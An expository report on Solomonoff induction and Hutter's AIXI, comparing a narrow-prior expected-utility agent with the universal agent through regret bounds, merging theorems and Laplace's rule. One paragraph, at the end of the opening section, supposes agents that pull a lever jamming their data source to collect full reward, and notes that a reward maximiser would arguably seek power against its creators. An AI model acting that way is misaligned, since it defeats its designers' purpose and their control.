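# When an expected-utility maximiser approximates a universal agent, and when it does not

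## The two agents and the question between them

Expected-utility theory is the standard account of rational choice under uncertainty. An agent assigns probabilities to the ways the world might be and a utility to each outcome, then chooses the act with the highest average utility, weighted by those probabilities. The theory does not specify where the probabilities come from. In practice, a modeller chooses a family of models (such as coins with different biases) and a prior, which assigns an initial probability to each member. Anything outside the family starts with probability zero, and updating by Bayes' rule can never raise that probability.

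In 1964 Ray Solomonoff, a founder of algorithmic information theory, published a prior that gives positive weight to every process a computer program can generate, rather than only to such a narrow family. Processes generated by shorter programs get more weight. In 2000 the computer scientist Marcus Hutter combined this prior with expected utility and named the resulting ideal agent AIXI.

In this report, the rational agent is an expected-utility maximiser whose prior covers a fixed, limited class of environments, and the universal agent is one that uses Solomonoff's prior. No computer can run the universal agent exactly, but it is useful as a standard of comparison. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (Rathmanner and Hutter, 2011) recommends Solomonoff's theory to philosophers for the same purpose. The comparison raises the questions of when the rational agent does nearly what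 the universal agent would do, what happens to that agreement when the environment does something unforeseen, and what then happens to each agent's original goal.

*Towards a Universal Theory of Artificial Intelligence* (Hutter, 2000) combines two theories. Decision theory solves the problem of how to act when the agent knows the probabilities that govern its environment, as in backgammon. Solomonoff's theory solves the problem of prediction when those probabilities are unknown, provided that the predictor cannot influence what it predicts, as in weather forecasting. Neither theory is enough for a poker player or a driver, who doesn't know the probabilities and also influences the environment. Hutter proposed keeping the decision rule from decision theory and replacing the unknown distribution with Solomonoff's prior.

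### Actions, percepts and expected utility

The agent and the environment take turns. In round $t$ the agent performs an action $a_t$ and the environment returns a percept $e_t$, which consists of an observation and, in the most common version, a numerical reward $r_t$. The history $h_{<t} = a_1e_1\dots a_{t-1}e_{t-1}$ is the record of all earlier rounds. A policy $\pi$ maps each history to a next action. An environment $\nu$ maps each history and action to probabilities for the next percept, $\nu(e_t \mid h_{<t}a_t)$.

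This set-up assumes very little. The environment need not have states that the agent can observe, and situations need not recur. In *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, Hutter (2003) treats the complete history as the state, so each state occurs at most once in the agent's life.

Suppose first that the agent knows the environment $\nu$ and will live until round $m$. The value of a policy is the total reward it can expect, and the best action in round $k$ is

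$$a_k = \arg\max_{a_k}\sum_{e_k}\cdots\max_{a_m}\sum_{e_m}\,(r_k+\dots+r_m)\;\nu(e_{k:m}\mid h_{<k}\,a_{k:m}).$$

The formula describes a tree of possible futures. The agent averages over percepts according to their probabilities where the environment moves, and takes the best branch where it moves itself. It works back from the last round to the present, and the maxima and sums alternate because a later action may depend on an earlier percept. The agent maximises the expected sum of rewards, not just the next one. In Hutter's example of a series of chess games with a reward only for a win, an agent that looked one move ahead would play terrible chess.

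*Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) generalises the sum of rewards to any continuous utility function $u$ on whole histories. Continuity means, roughly, that events far enough in the future make little difference to the utility. Without it, there may be no best policy. Suppose an agent has two buttons, one of which does nothing while the other gives a reward of $1-1/t$ the first time the agent presses it, in round $t$. The agent should press the second button at some point, but waiting one more round is always better, so no policy is best.

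When the agent does not know the environment, it has a class $\mathcal M$ of candidates and a weight $w_\nu>0$ for each, with weights that add up to at most one. It then forms the mixture

$$\xi(e_{1:t}\mid a_{1:t}) = \sum_{\nu\in\mathcal M} w_\nu\,\nu(e_{1:t}\mid a_{1:t}),$$

which is its overall probability for a course of percepts, given its actions. By Bayes' rule the weight of a candidate after history $h$ is its original weight times the probability it gave to what happened, divided by the probability the mixture gave to it. Candidates that predicted well gain at the expense of the others. The agent puts $\xi$ into the decision rule where $\nu$ stood. It needs no separate learning procedure, since the conditional probabilities of $\xi$ already contain the updating.

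The most important property of mixtures here is dominance. Because $\xi$ is a sum of non-negative terms, it is at least as large as any one of them, so $\xi \ge w_\nu\,\nu$ on every history. If a candidate $\nu$ assigns a history high probability, the mixture can therefore assign it a very low probability only if the weight $w_\nu$ is very small.

### A guessing game

A small example shows most of the ways the two agents can agree or differ. Each round, the agent guesses the next symbol of a binary sequence and earns 1 if it is right. Its guesses do not affect the sequence, so it can treat each round separately instead of searching the tree of possible futures. It guesses 1 if the probability of a 1 is above one half, and 0 if it is below.

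Let the rational agent assume that the symbols come from a coin with a fixed but unknown probability $\theta$ of showing 1, with every value of $\theta$ between 0 and 1 equally likely at the start. This is the model of Bayes and Laplace, which Hutter (2007), in *On Universal Prediction and Bayesian Confirmation*, works through in detail. The class is continuous, so an integral takes the place of the sum. A sequence with $n_1$ ones and $n_0$ zeros, $n$ symbols in all, has probability

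$$\xi(x)=\int_0^1\theta^{n_1}(1-\theta)^{n_0}\,d\theta=\frac{n_1!\,n_0!}{(n+1)!},$$

and dividing the value for $x$ followed by a 1 by the value for $x$ gives Laplace's rule of succession:

$$\xi(1\mid x)=\frac{n_1+1}{n+2}.$$

Laplace applied the rule of succession to the sunrise. He assumed the sun had risen on 1,826,213 days since creation, which gave a 1 in 1,826,215 chance that it would not rise the next day. The agent in the game guesses whichever symbol has appeared more often.

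A well-known defect of the rule is that the agent gives probability zero to the hypothesis that the sequence consists of ones for ever, even after seeing a billion ones. After $n$ ones in a row, the probability that the next $k$ symbols are also ones is $(n+1)/(n+k+1)$, which approaches 1 as $n$ grows with $k$ fixed, but falls to zero as $k$ grows with $n$ fixed. This happens because the uniform prior spreads its probability over a continuum and leaves none for the single point $\theta=1$. Laplace recognised that his rule did not suit cases where background knowledge makes a universal law plausible, according to *J. B. S. Haldane's Rule of Succession* (2023), a paper on a repair that the biologist Haldane proposed.

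In the 2007 paper, Hutter fixes this by putting half of the prior on $\theta=1$ and spreading the other half evenly. After $n$ ones, the probability of ones for ever is then $(n+1)/(n+2)$, and the probability that the next symbol is a 0 drops from $1/(n+2)$ to $1/(n+2)^2$. A single 0 rules out $\theta=1$, after which the two priors give identical predictions. But other values of $\theta$ are special too, such as those for a fair coin or a coin that shows 1 one time in six, and they should also have some probability of their own. Hutter concludes that every $\theta$ a program can compute should have positive weight, and the same reasoning extends beyond coins.

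### Solomonoff's prior

Spreading weight over all computable hypotheses requires a rule for how much each one gets. Rathmanner and Hutter trace the two parts of this rule to old maxims. Epicurus advised keeping every explanation that fits the observations, so every hypothesis should get some weight. William of Occam is famous for preferring the simplest explanation, so simpler hypotheses should get more.

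Kolmogorov complexity makes "simple" exact. Fix a universal Turing machine $U$, an abstract computer that can imitate any other when given a suitable program, and require that no valid program be the beginning of another. The complexity of a string $x$ is the length in bits of the shortest program that prints it:

$$K(x)=\min_p\{\ell(p): U(p)=x\}.$$

A million ones have low complexity, since a few words of code will print them. A typical record of a million coin tosses has a complexity of about a million bits, because nothing shorter than writing it out will produce it. The complexity $K(\nu)$ of an environment is the complexity of a code for it. No program can compute $K$ in general, though a program can approach it from above by finding shorter and shorter programs. The choice of $U$ shifts every complexity by at most a constant, but it can still matter for an agent that acts. *Embedded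 Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) recalls that a bad choice of universal prior can keep AIXI from ever coming to act optimally.

Solomonoff's mixture, with the weights in their usual modern form, is

$$\xi_U(x)=\sum_{\nu\in\mathcal M_U}2^{-K(\nu)}\,\nu(x).$$

Each extra bit of complexity halves a hypothesis's weight. Because no program is the beginning of another, the weights add up to at most one (Kraft's inequality). A second definition, which agrees with the first up to a constant factor, needs no list of hypotheses. It is the probability that the machine $U$ produces output beginning with $x$ when its program is made of fair coin tosses. A program of length $\ell$ comes up with probability $2^{-\ell}$, so this probability is the sum of $2^{-\ell(p)}$ over the programs $p$ whose output starts with $x$. The second definition also shows how an agent that believes in deterministic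 programs can believe in coins, since a program may read further random bits from its input and turn them into tosses.

The class $\mathcal M_U$ is slightly odd, and the oddity has consequences for utility. One would like it to contain all computable probability distributions and nothing else. But no algorithm can tell which programs compute a proper distribution, because some of them print $x$ and then stop, or run on for ever in silence, and the halting problem prevents anyone from weeding these out. The logician Leonid Levin's remedy was to admit them. Members of $\mathcal M_U$ are lower semicomputable, which means that a program can approximate their values from below, and they are semimeasures: the probabilities of the possible continuations of $x$ may add up to less than the probability of $x$,

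$$\nu(x)\;\ge\;\sum_{a}\nu(xa).$$

Wyeth and Hutter consider two readings of the missing probability. On the more common reading, it is the chance that the interaction ends, in effect that the agent dies. They illustrate this with an environment in which action 1 safely gives a reward of 1, while action 2 gives a reward of 2 but ends the interaction with probability one half each time. With rewards discounted by half each round, always choosing action 1 has value 1 and always choosing action 2 has value 2/3. On the other reading, the missing probability represents ignorance: some hypotheses have stopped making predictions, and the agent has no grounds for distributing their share of the probability. A cautious agent can then assume the worst continuation. If rewards are never negative and may be zero, the two readings give the same values, because the worst continuation gives no reward, just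 as death does. With negative rewards, the values differ. Wyeth and Hutter know of no strong argument that the missing probability tends to match a real chance of death.

### AIXI

The remaining step is to let the hypotheses respond to actions. In place of programs that print a sequence, take programs $q$ that read the agent's actions one at a time and print a percept after each. The AIXI agent chooses

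$$a_k=\arg\max_{a_k}\sum_{e_k}\cdots\max_{a_m}\sum_{e_m}\,(r_k+\dots+r_m)\sum_{q\,:\,q(a_{1:m})=e_{1:m}}2^{-\ell(q)}.$$

The agent keeps every program that would have produced exactly the percepts so far, given the actions so far. It weights each program by two to the power of minus its length, runs them all forward under every possible plan, and takes the first action of the plan with the highest weighted reward. The agent conditions on actions and has no beliefs about them. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) points out that the weighted mixture of programs is not even a semimeasure when read as a function of the whole string of actions and percepts.

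Set beside the rule for a known environment, the formula has the same maxima, the same sums and the same rewards. Only the probability at the end has changed. Wyeth and Hutter's more general definition makes this plainer still, since it defines AIXI as the policy that maximises the expectation of $u$ under the universal mixture $\xi^{AI}$,

$$\pi^{AIXI}=\arg\max_\pi V^{\pi}_{\xi^{AI},\,u}.$$

The value is still an expected utility when the probabilities are defective. On the death reading, Wyeth and Hutter construct an ordinary probability measure over finite and infinite histories, and the value is the ordinary expectation of utility under that measure. Even the pessimistic rule for the other reading is an expected utility, with a utility function that assigns each broken-off history the worst value its continuations could have had.

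So the universal agent is an expected-utility maximiser, and it differs from the rational agent only in which hypotheses it considers possible and how much weight it gives them. In the guessing game, a short program can compute the formula $n_1!\,n_0!/(n+1)!$, so Laplace's whole mixture, including its prior and updating, is just one of the universal agent's hypotheses. By dominance, the universal agent can never give a sequence much less probability than the rational agent does, but the reverse is not guaranteed.

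### What rationality settles and what it leaves open

In two 2011 papers, Peter Sunehag and Hutter examined whether rationality alone can decide between the two agents' priors if the agents share a decision rule. Their results show fairly precisely how far rationality can settle that choice.

*Axioms for Rational Reinforcement Learning* (Sunehag and Hutter, 2011) starts from contracts, each of which lists a payoff, positive or negative, for every possible outcome of an uncertain event. An agent can accept or reject a contract, and its choices must meet four conditions. First, it has a verdict on every contract. Second, it accepts a contract exactly when it would reject the same contract with all signs reversed. Third, adding acceptable contracts together, or multiplying one by a positive number, gives another acceptable contract. Fourth, it accepts every contract that has no negative payoffs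 and never accepts one whose payoffs are all negative.

They derive probabilities from this. A contract can be represented as a point in space, with one coordinate per outcome. The acceptable points form a cone, the rejectable ones form its mirror image, and together they fill the space. Two such cones can only meet along a flat boundary through the origin, and the direction perpendicular to that boundary gives one non-negative number per outcome. Scaled to add up to one, these numbers are the agent's probabilities, and the agent accepts a contract when its expected payoff is positive. In the guessing game, an agent that is indifferent to a contract that wins 1 if the next symbol is a 1 and loses 3 if it is a 0 assigns probability 3/4 to a 1.

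The same construction yields Bayes' rule. Once the first of two horse races is over, a bet on the second is equivalent to a bet on the pair that pays nothing unless the first race ended as it did. An agent that has judged every bet on the pair has therefore already judged the bet on the second race.

For an agent that acts, the uncertain event is which environment it is in, and each policy is a contract that pays $V_\nu^\pi$, the reward $\pi$ would earn in $\nu$, if $\nu$ is the true environment. A rational agent therefore chooses a policy that maximises the weighted mixture $\sum_\nu w_\nu V_\nu^\pi$. If there are infinitely many environments, an agent can satisfy all four axioms and still give every environment zero weight, by considering only the average payoff far down the list. Sunehag and Hutter exclude such agents by adding a condition that the agent must judge an infinite contract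 the same way it judges the contract's first $N$ entries, once $N$ is large enough.

The requirement that the agent judge every contract is a strong assumption, and most of the argument depends on it. Sunehag and Hutter concede that an agent with only one task may not need numbers. Someone who wants a pizza on time, for example, only needs to think one company more punctual than another. Leonard Savage, whose 1954 axioms are the best-known ancestor of these, confined his theory to what he called small worlds. Even if all the axioms are granted, they don't determine the weights. Laplace's mixture and Solomonoff's both satisfy them, and so does an agent that puts zero weight on everything except coins, because the axioms require only consistency. The weights also depend on more than belief. Sunehag and Hutter show that the same initial choice can come from maximising expected reward under one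 set of weights, or from maximising the expected fraction of the best achievable reward under another. The two criteria begin to lead to different choices only after updating.

Rationality alone does not single out Solomonoff's weights. The companion paper, *Principles of Solomonoff Induction and AIXI* (Sunehag and Hutter, 2011), adds three principles to do so. Computability requires the agent to deliver its prediction as a program, so programs are the alternatives it must have beliefs about. Time consistency forbids the agent to change its relative preference between alternatives that the evidence has not contradicted, and the paper derives updating by conditional probability from this. Indifference sets the starting weights by requiring the agent to treat every possible next letter of a code as equally likely.

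The probabilities that indifference assigns depend on the code, as an example from Sunehag and Hutter shows. A box contains an apple, an orange or a carrot. If the code first separates fruit from vegetables and then divides the fruit, the carrot gets probability 1/2 and the apple and the orange get 1/4 each. If each object has its own letter, all three get 1/3. Neither answer is more rational. Sunehag and Hutter respond by using the programs of a universal machine as the code. A program of $\ell$ letters then gets weight $2^{-\ell}$, and the result is Solomonoff's prior. The weights of a universal code are smaller than those of any other computable code by at most a factor of $2^k$, where $k$ is the length of the program that translates from one to the other. This makes the choice of code less arbitrary, but somebody still has to choose the machine, and the factor can be large.

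The universal agent's advantage over the rational agent therefore lies in its wider class of hypotheses and in its weights, which follow from a convention about codes that is hard to improve on but cannot be proved correct. The universal agent is no more rational in the sense of the axioms.

### When are two agents close?

"Approximates" can mean at least three things. Here $\xi_R$ and $\pi_R$ are the rational agent's mixture and policy, $\xi_U$ and $\pi_U$ are the universal agent's, and $\mu$ is the true environment.

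- The agents are close in prediction after history $h$ if $\xi_R(e\mid ha)$ and $\xi_U(e\mid ha)$ differ little for every next percept $e$.
- They are close in value if $V_\mu^{\pi_R}(h)$ and $V_\mu^{\pi_U}(h)$ differ little, so that over the horizon they would earn nearly the same in the environment they are actually in.
- They agree in action if $\pi_R(h)=\pi_U(h)$.

In the guessing game, whether a difference in prediction changes the action depends on the utility function. Nobody can compute the universal agent's exact predictions, but Hutter's repaired prior, with half its weight on "always 1", can stand in for a richer one. After ten ones in a row, Laplace's rule gives the next 1 a probability of 11/12, or about 0.92, and the repaired prior gives it about 0.99. Both agents guess 1. Now suppose the agent may decline to guess, and a bet on 1 wins 1 if correct and loses 50 if not. Betting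 is worthwhile only if the probability of a 1 is above 50/51, or about 0.98, so the Laplacian agent declines and the other accepts, even though neither has seen any new data.

A longer horizon has a similar effect. The agents' probabilities for ten further ones in a row are 0.52 and 0.96, so a modest difference over one step becomes a large one over ten. Conversely, if one agent assigns a probability of 0.501 to a 1 and the other assigns 0.499, their guesses differ but their expected earnings are almost equal.

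The problem is worse when actions change the environment. Solomonoff's theorem that his predictions converge to the truth in any computable environment carries over to AIXI, but Hutter noted in 2000 that it holds only along the history that actually occurs. A decision requires comparing that history with those that other actions would have produced, and the theorem does not guarantee accurate predictions for them. Hutter thought the good error bounds for pure prediction were reason to be confident that the actions would converge too, at least with a bounded horizon, but he did not claim to have proved it.

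An environment is stable if its law does not change and no single mistake in it is irreversible. A trap is a state from which the agent cannot recover its lost value, so a stable environment has no traps. An environment is realizable for an agent if it lies in that agent's hypothesis class, so realizability depends on the agent as well as the environment. The favourable case for agreement between the two agents is a stable environment that is realizable for both.

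Whether a law "changes" also depends partly on who is describing it. If a source behaves like a fair coin for a thousand rounds and then repeats 01 forever, an agent that knows only coins would say its law has changed. The universal agent can describe the whole sequence with one fixed program, slightly longer than a program for the coin alone.

"Unforeseen" is just as ambiguous. In the mildest case, the data are new but the law is familiar. A fair coin gives twelve zeros in a row with probability 1 in 4,096, but both agents have a hypothesis that covers this. The case is different if the source follows a law that only the universal agent can represent, such as strict alternation or the binary digits of $\pi$. The rational agent will then keep estimating the bias of a coin, even though no coin is producing the data.

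There may also be events that neither agent can represent, such as a source whose probabilities no program can even approximate. Hutter observes in the 2007 paper that finding such a source in nature would overturn the Church–Turing thesis, the doctrine that Turing machines capture everything computable. A more mundane example is an event that has no symbol in the alphabet of percepts. The designers fix that alphabet in advance, so neither agent can perceive the event as what it is.

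The last kind of novelty is an action that the agent has never tried. It doesn't arise in the plain guessing game, because the agent sees the next symbol whatever it guesses. But if the game also includes a lever that the agent has never pulled, the past symbols may contain no information about what the lever does. The two agents may then make identical predictions for everything they have ever done and still disagree about whether to pull it.

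All of this concerns agreement between the agents, which is distinct from alignment, the closeness of an agent's behaviour to what its designers intended. Suppose the designers want a good forecaster of the source, so they give a reward of 1 for each correct guess, but the lever jams the source so that it emits only ones. Two agents that both understand the lever will both pull it and receive the full reward forever, agreeing perfectly but leaving the designers without a forecaster. Wyeth and Hutter want utility functions other than reward partly because of a much larger version of this worry. An agent that maximises reward would arguably seek power at its creators' expense, whatever rewards they chose to give it. A rational agent whose models contain no hypothesis about the lever might leave it alone and go on forecasting. It would then serve these designers better than the universal agent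 would, despite approximating it poorly.

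## Stable environments that both agents can represent

The case that favours agreement is easiest to examine in the guessing game, because the agents there can differ only through their predictions. Most of the results follow from dominance, $\xi\ge w_\nu\,\nu$.

### How much a mixture can lose

Under log loss, an agent that gave probability $p$ to the symbol that then appeared incurs a loss of $-\log_2 p$ bits. The loss is zero if the agent was certain and correct, one bit if $p$ was 1/2, and ten bits if $p$ was 1/1,024. The total loss over a sequence $x$ is the sum of these losses, which equals the negative logarithm of the product of the step-by-step probabilities. That product is the probability the agent gave the whole sequence at the start, so the mixture's total loss is $-\log_2\xi(x)$.

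An agent's regret is the extra loss it suffers compared with one that knew the true environment. Let $\nu$ be any member of the class, and compare the mixture with an agent that uses $\nu$ alone. The regret is

$$\log_2\frac{\nu(x)}{\xi(x)}\;\le\;\log_2\frac{\nu(x)}{w_\nu\,\nu(x)}\;=\;\log_2\frac{1}{w_\nu}.$$

If any predictor in the pool does well, so does the mixture. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, treats this result as a form of optimality because it holds on every sequence, whatever process produced it. The universal agent gives each predictor $\nu$ the weight $2^{-K(\nu)}$, so its regret relative to $\nu$ is at most $K(\nu)$ bits.

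If the true environment produces one fixed sequence, the bound also limits the number of wrong guesses. An agent guesses wrongly only if it gave the correct symbol a probability of 1/2 or less, so each wrong guess adds at least one bit to its log loss. It can therefore make at most $\log_2(1/w_\mu)$ wrong guesses, as the thesis *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) points out.

In a random environment even an agent that knows $\mu$ guesses wrongly now and then, so it is better to compare probabilities. Let $p_t$ be the true probability that symbol $t$ is a 1, given the sequence so far, and let $q_t$ be the mixture's probability for it. Averaged over the sequences that $\mu$ generates, and with natural logarithms, the regret is a sum over rounds of the expected values of

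$$d_t=p_t\ln\frac{p_t}{q_t}+(1-p_t)\ln\frac{1-p_t}{1-q_t},$$

which is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two predictions. This quantity is never smaller than $2(q_t-p_t)^2$. Both are zero when $q_t=p_t$. As $q_t$ moves away from $p_t$, the divergence grows at the rate $|q_t-p_t|/(q_t(1-q_t))$ and the square at the rate $4|q_t-p_t|$, and $q_t(1-q_t)$ is never more than 1/4. Combining this with the bound on regret gives

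$$\sum_{t=1}^{\infty}\mathbf E\big[(q_t-p_t)^2\big]\;\le\;\tfrac12\ln\frac{1}{w_\mu}.$$

For the universal agent, the right-hand side is $\tfrac12K(\mu)\ln 2$, or about $0.35\,K(\mu)$. This is Solomonoff's 1978 convergence theorem. The version in Rathmanner and Hutter sums the errors on both symbols, which doubles the bound. An infinite sum of squares is finite only if its terms shrink to zero, so the mixture's predictions converge to the true probabilities with probability one.

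The derivation assumes that the probabilities of 0 and 1 add up to one, but in Solomonoff's mixture, which is a semimeasure, they do not. Rescaling the two probabilities at every step fixes this. Leike and Hutter (2015) note in *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* that rescaling never lowers the probability of a sequence, so dominance still holds, and therefore so does the bound.

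### From one truth to two agents

Solomonoff's theorem concerns the next symbol. David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved a stronger theorem in 1962, which covers every event that can be defined on the infinite future, including "the ones never end" and "half of all later symbols are ones". Its condition is absolute continuity: every event that has positive probability under $\mu$ must have positive probability under $\xi$. If so, then with $\mu$-probability one

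$$\sup_A\big|\,\xi(A\mid x_{<t})-\mu(A\mid x_{<t})\,\big|\;\to\;0,$$

where $x_{<t}$ is the sequence before round $t$ and $A$ ranges over all events. Dominance implies the condition, since $\xi(A)\ge w_\mu\,\mu(A)$ for every $A$.

The condition is also close to necessary. *Merging and testing opinions* (2014) proves that an agent which gives every finite history positive probability cannot merge with the truth in this sense unless absolute continuity holds. In the extreme case, the agent gives probability zero to something that will happen, and updating can never raise that probability.

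Suppose both agents' priors dominate the true environment $\mu$. Each agent's probabilities approach those of $\mu$, so by the triangle inequality the two agents' probabilities approach each other. Neither agent needs to know anything about the other's prior. In the guessing game, both agents see the same sequence whatever they guess, so the argument covers every history. In an environment that responds to actions, it covers only histories that both agents' actions produce.

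Convergence with probability one allows exceptions. Sterkenburg notes that for any two of Solomonoff's universal predictors, such as two built on different machines, there are sequences on which their predictions never converge. These sequences don't matter in a computable environment, because together they have probability zero there.

The rational agent's mixture $\xi_R$ is usually one of the universal agent's hypotheses, as Laplace's is in the guessing game. In that case, the theorem implies that the rational agent, whose prior amounts to taking $\xi_R$ as the truth, must be certain that the universal agent's predictions will approach its own. The universal agent has no reason to be equally confident that the rational agent's predictions will approach its own, since it also gives weight to laws outside the rational agent's class.

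None of these proofs requires the law to stay the same. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* stresses that Bayesian predictions converge even when the future differs from the past, provided the class contains the true law. Game theorists call this condition a grain of truth. For prediction, stability matters mainly because a narrow class is more likely to contain a fixed law than a changing one.

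### The price of generality

Both agents converge, but they may need very different amounts of data. If the rational agent has four equally likely hypotheses, one of them true, the true one has weight 1/4 and the agent's regret is at most 2 bits. If the shortest program for the same environment is 50 bits long, the universal agent gives that environment weight $2^{-50}$ and its regret is at most 50 bits. The 50 is only an example, and the length of the shortest program depends on the universal machine. If translating programs from one machine to another takes 100 bits, a complexity of 50 bits on the first could be as much as 150 on the second.

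The other bounds follow from the same two weights. The last row of the table uses Hutter's result for decisions whose loss in each round lies between 0 and 1. If $L_\mu$ is the total expected loss of an agent that knows $\mu$, and $L_\xi$ that of the mixture, then $\sqrt{L_\xi}-\sqrt{L_\mu}\le\sqrt{2\ln(1/w_\mu)}$.

| Upper bound | Four equal hypotheses | Universal agent, 50-bit truth |
|---|---|---|
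| Log-loss regret | 2 bits | 50 bits |
| Wrong guesses, if the truth is a fixed sequence | 2 | 50 |
| Summed expected squared error | 0.7 | 17.3 |
| Expected number of rounds with a probability off by more than 0.1 | 69 | 1,733 |
| Total expected loss, where an informed agent would lose 100 | 136 | 336 |

These are upper bounds, and the universal agent may do much better, but it can still do considerably worse than the rational agent. Suppose a source repeats one block of 40 symbols forever, and the rational agent knows that the block is one of four, which differ in their first two symbols. It incurs a loss of one bit on each of those two symbols and predicts perfectly afterwards. If the block has no short description, the universal agent can do little better than chance during the first pass. It gets about 20 of the 40 symbols wrong and starts to predict well only when the block repeats.

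A better general-purpose prior would not prevent these errors. There are $2^{40}$ possible blocks, and averaged over all of them, every predictor gets half of the first 40 symbols wrong. Hutter uses a similar counting argument to show that, in most environments, a predictor must make a number of errors proportional to the environment's complexity. Rathmanner and Hutter therefore recommend the smallest class that contains the truth and priors that reflect what one knows. They make an exception for universal induction because it must not rule out any hypothesis in advance.

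Two further results from Hutter tighten the error bounds. The first bounds the agent's remaining error after $n$ observations in terms of the complexity of the environment given those observations, plus a small term for $n$. In his example, the agent repeatedly sees the same complex picture, which takes about a million bits to describe. The bound on total errors is therefore about a million, which is too large to be useful. After the agent has seen the picture once, "the same again" is a very short description of the future, so the bound on further errors shrinks to a small constant.

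The second result is that most of the rational agent's advantage disappears when the universal agent has the same background knowledge. The rational agent learned faster because its designers had already built in much of what the universal agent had to learn. Designers can instead write what they know on an extra input tape, and the universal agent can then measure complexity relative to it. If the tape lists the four blocks, a few bits are enough to pick out the right one.

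A narrow class doesn't always give a smaller loss. Laplace's model has only one parameter, but it gives no single bias positive weight, so the constant bound does not apply. For a typical bias, the regret grows like half the logarithm of the number of rounds. On an endless run of ones, Laplace's agent gives the first $n$ symbols probability $1/(n+1)$, so its loss is $\log_2(n+1)$ bits, which is about 10 after a thousand ones and about 20 after a million. The universal agent's loss on the same sequence never exceeds a constant, because a short program prints ones forever.

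### A thousand ones

Predictions of the next symbol barely reflect this slow growth in regret. After 1,000 ones, Laplace's rule gives a probability of 1001/1002, or about 0.999, that the next symbol is also a one. The squared errors of these predictions sum to only 0.64 over the infinite run, less than the 0.7 that the agent with four hypotheses might incur.

Over a longer stretch the picture changes. The probability that the next 1,000 symbols are all ones is the product of 1,000 one-step probabilities, and it collapses:

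$$\frac{1001}{1002}\cdot\frac{1002}{1003}\cdots\frac{2000}{2001}=\frac{1001}{2001}\approx 0.50.$$

Each factor is within a thousandth of the true value, but the product is off by a half. More data do not help if the length of the sequence to be predicted grows in proportion to the data. After a million ones, Laplace's agent still gives a further million ones a probability of about one half.

The universal agent behaves differently, and Hutter's proof takes two lines. As $n$ grows, the probability $\xi_U(1^n)$ of $n$ ones in a row can only fall. By dominance it can never fall below the weight $w$ of the hypothesis "ones for ever", so it approaches some limit $c\ge w>0$. The probability of $k$ further ones is therefore

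$$\frac{\xi_U(1^{n+k})}{\xi_U(1^n)}\;\to\;\frac{c}{c}=1 .$$

This holds whether $k$ is fixed or grows with $n$. The probability that the ones never end, $c/\xi_U(1^n)$, also tends to 1. For Laplace's agent the limit $c$ is zero, so the argument fails at the last step.

Hutter shows that after $n$ ones, the universal agent's probability for a 0 is $2^{-K(n)}$, up to a constant factor. Since $K(n)$ is small whenever $n$ is easy to describe, the agent assigns a higher probability to a 0 after $2^{20}$ ones than after a number of similar size that has no short description. It is therefore not more confident than Laplace's rule at every step. But its probabilities for a 0 have a finite sum over all $n$, whereas Laplace's, which are $1/(n+2)$, add up to infinity. An agent can be sure that the ones will continue forever only if its probabilities for a 0 at each step have a finite sum. Solomonoff's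 theorem guarantees only a finite sum of squared errors, which is not enough.

### Strong and weak merging

*Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* gives the standard names for this difference. An agent merges strongly with the truth if its probabilities for all events converge to the true probabilities, as in the Blackwell–Dubins theorem. It merges weakly if, for every fixed $d$, this holds for events that concern only the next $d$ symbols. Laplace's agent merges weakly with every coin. This includes a coin that always shows 1, because the probability the agent assigns to the next $d$ symbols all being 1 tends to 1 for every fixed $d$.

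No agent can merge strongly with every coin. With probability one, coins with different biases produce ones at different long-run frequencies, so to merge strongly with a coin, an agent must give positive probability to that coin's frequency. There are uncountably many possible biases, but only countably many can have positive probability without the total exceeding one. The universal agent has the same limit, but it gives positive probability to every bias that a program can compute.

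A still weaker notion, almost weak merging, allows an agent to be wrong in a vanishing fraction of rounds. In the thesis's example, the true sequence is all ones. The predictor assigns probability 1 to each next 1, except in increasingly rare rounds, when it assigns one half. Its average error tends to zero, but it never stops making large errors in those rare rounds. A low average error would not protect an agent that faced an important bet in one of them.

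### When agreement extends to values and actions

An agent's utility function determines whether the trouble with long runs affects its values. Suppose Laplace's agent earns one point for each correct guess over the next 1,000 rounds and always guesses 1. It gives each future symbol a probability of 1001/1002 of being a 1, however far ahead, so it expects to earn about 999 points. It also thinks there is about a 50% chance that at least one 0 will appear in those rounds, but each 0 loses it only one point.

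If the rewards instead stop at the first 0, Laplace's agent expects only about 693, because it gets each round's reward only if every symbol up to that point is a 1. An agent with Hutter's repaired prior, which puts half its weight on "always 1", can again stand in for the universal agent. It gives the full run of 1,000 ones a probability of 0.9995 and expects more than 999. If both agents may take a guaranteed reward of 800 instead of playing, Laplace's agent takes it and the other agent plays, even though their probabilities for the next symbol differ by less than a thousandth. If the symbols are all ones, Laplace's agent gets 200 less than it would have by playing.

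Strong merging rules out such cases. Suppose that total utility lies between 0 and 1 and that an agent's probability for every event is within $\delta$ of the truth. Then its estimate of the value of any policy is within $\delta$ of the true value. The policy it considers best is therefore at most $2\delta$ worse than the best policy, since it may overrate its own choice by $\delta$ and underrate the best by $\delta$. If this holds for both agents, the true values of their chosen policies differ by at most $2\delta$.

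Weak merging is enough if the utility depends on a fixed number of upcoming rounds, or if the agent discounts later rewards at a fixed rate. With a discount of 1 per cent a round, rounds beyond the next 500 carry less than 1 per cent of the total weight. After a million ones, Laplace's agent gives 500 further ones a probability of 0.9995, so it and the universal agent will value that future almost identically. Strong merging is needed if the horizon grows in proportion to the agent's age.

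If the environment responds to actions, the agents' probabilities must be this accurate under every policy they compare. The merging theorems alone do not guarantee that accuracy.

Both agents choose the best action if its true value exceeds that of every other action by more than $2\delta$. If the margin is smaller, they may choose differently, but neither can lose more than $2\delta$ in true value by its choice.

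In the guessing game, the margin depends on how far the true probability of a 1 is from one half. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* proves that if this distance is always at least $\varepsilon$, then from some round on, an agent whose prior dominates the truth always makes the same guess as one that knows the truth, and that the expected number of extra wrong guesses is at most $\ln(1/w_\mu)/\varepsilon$. For a coin that shows 1 six times in ten, this bound is about 14 for the agent with four hypotheses and 347 for the universal agent with a 50-bit truth. Agents can also make the same guesses while holding different beliefs. If a coin shows 1 a third of the time, an agent permanently convinced that the figure is a quarter still always makes the best guess, which is 0.

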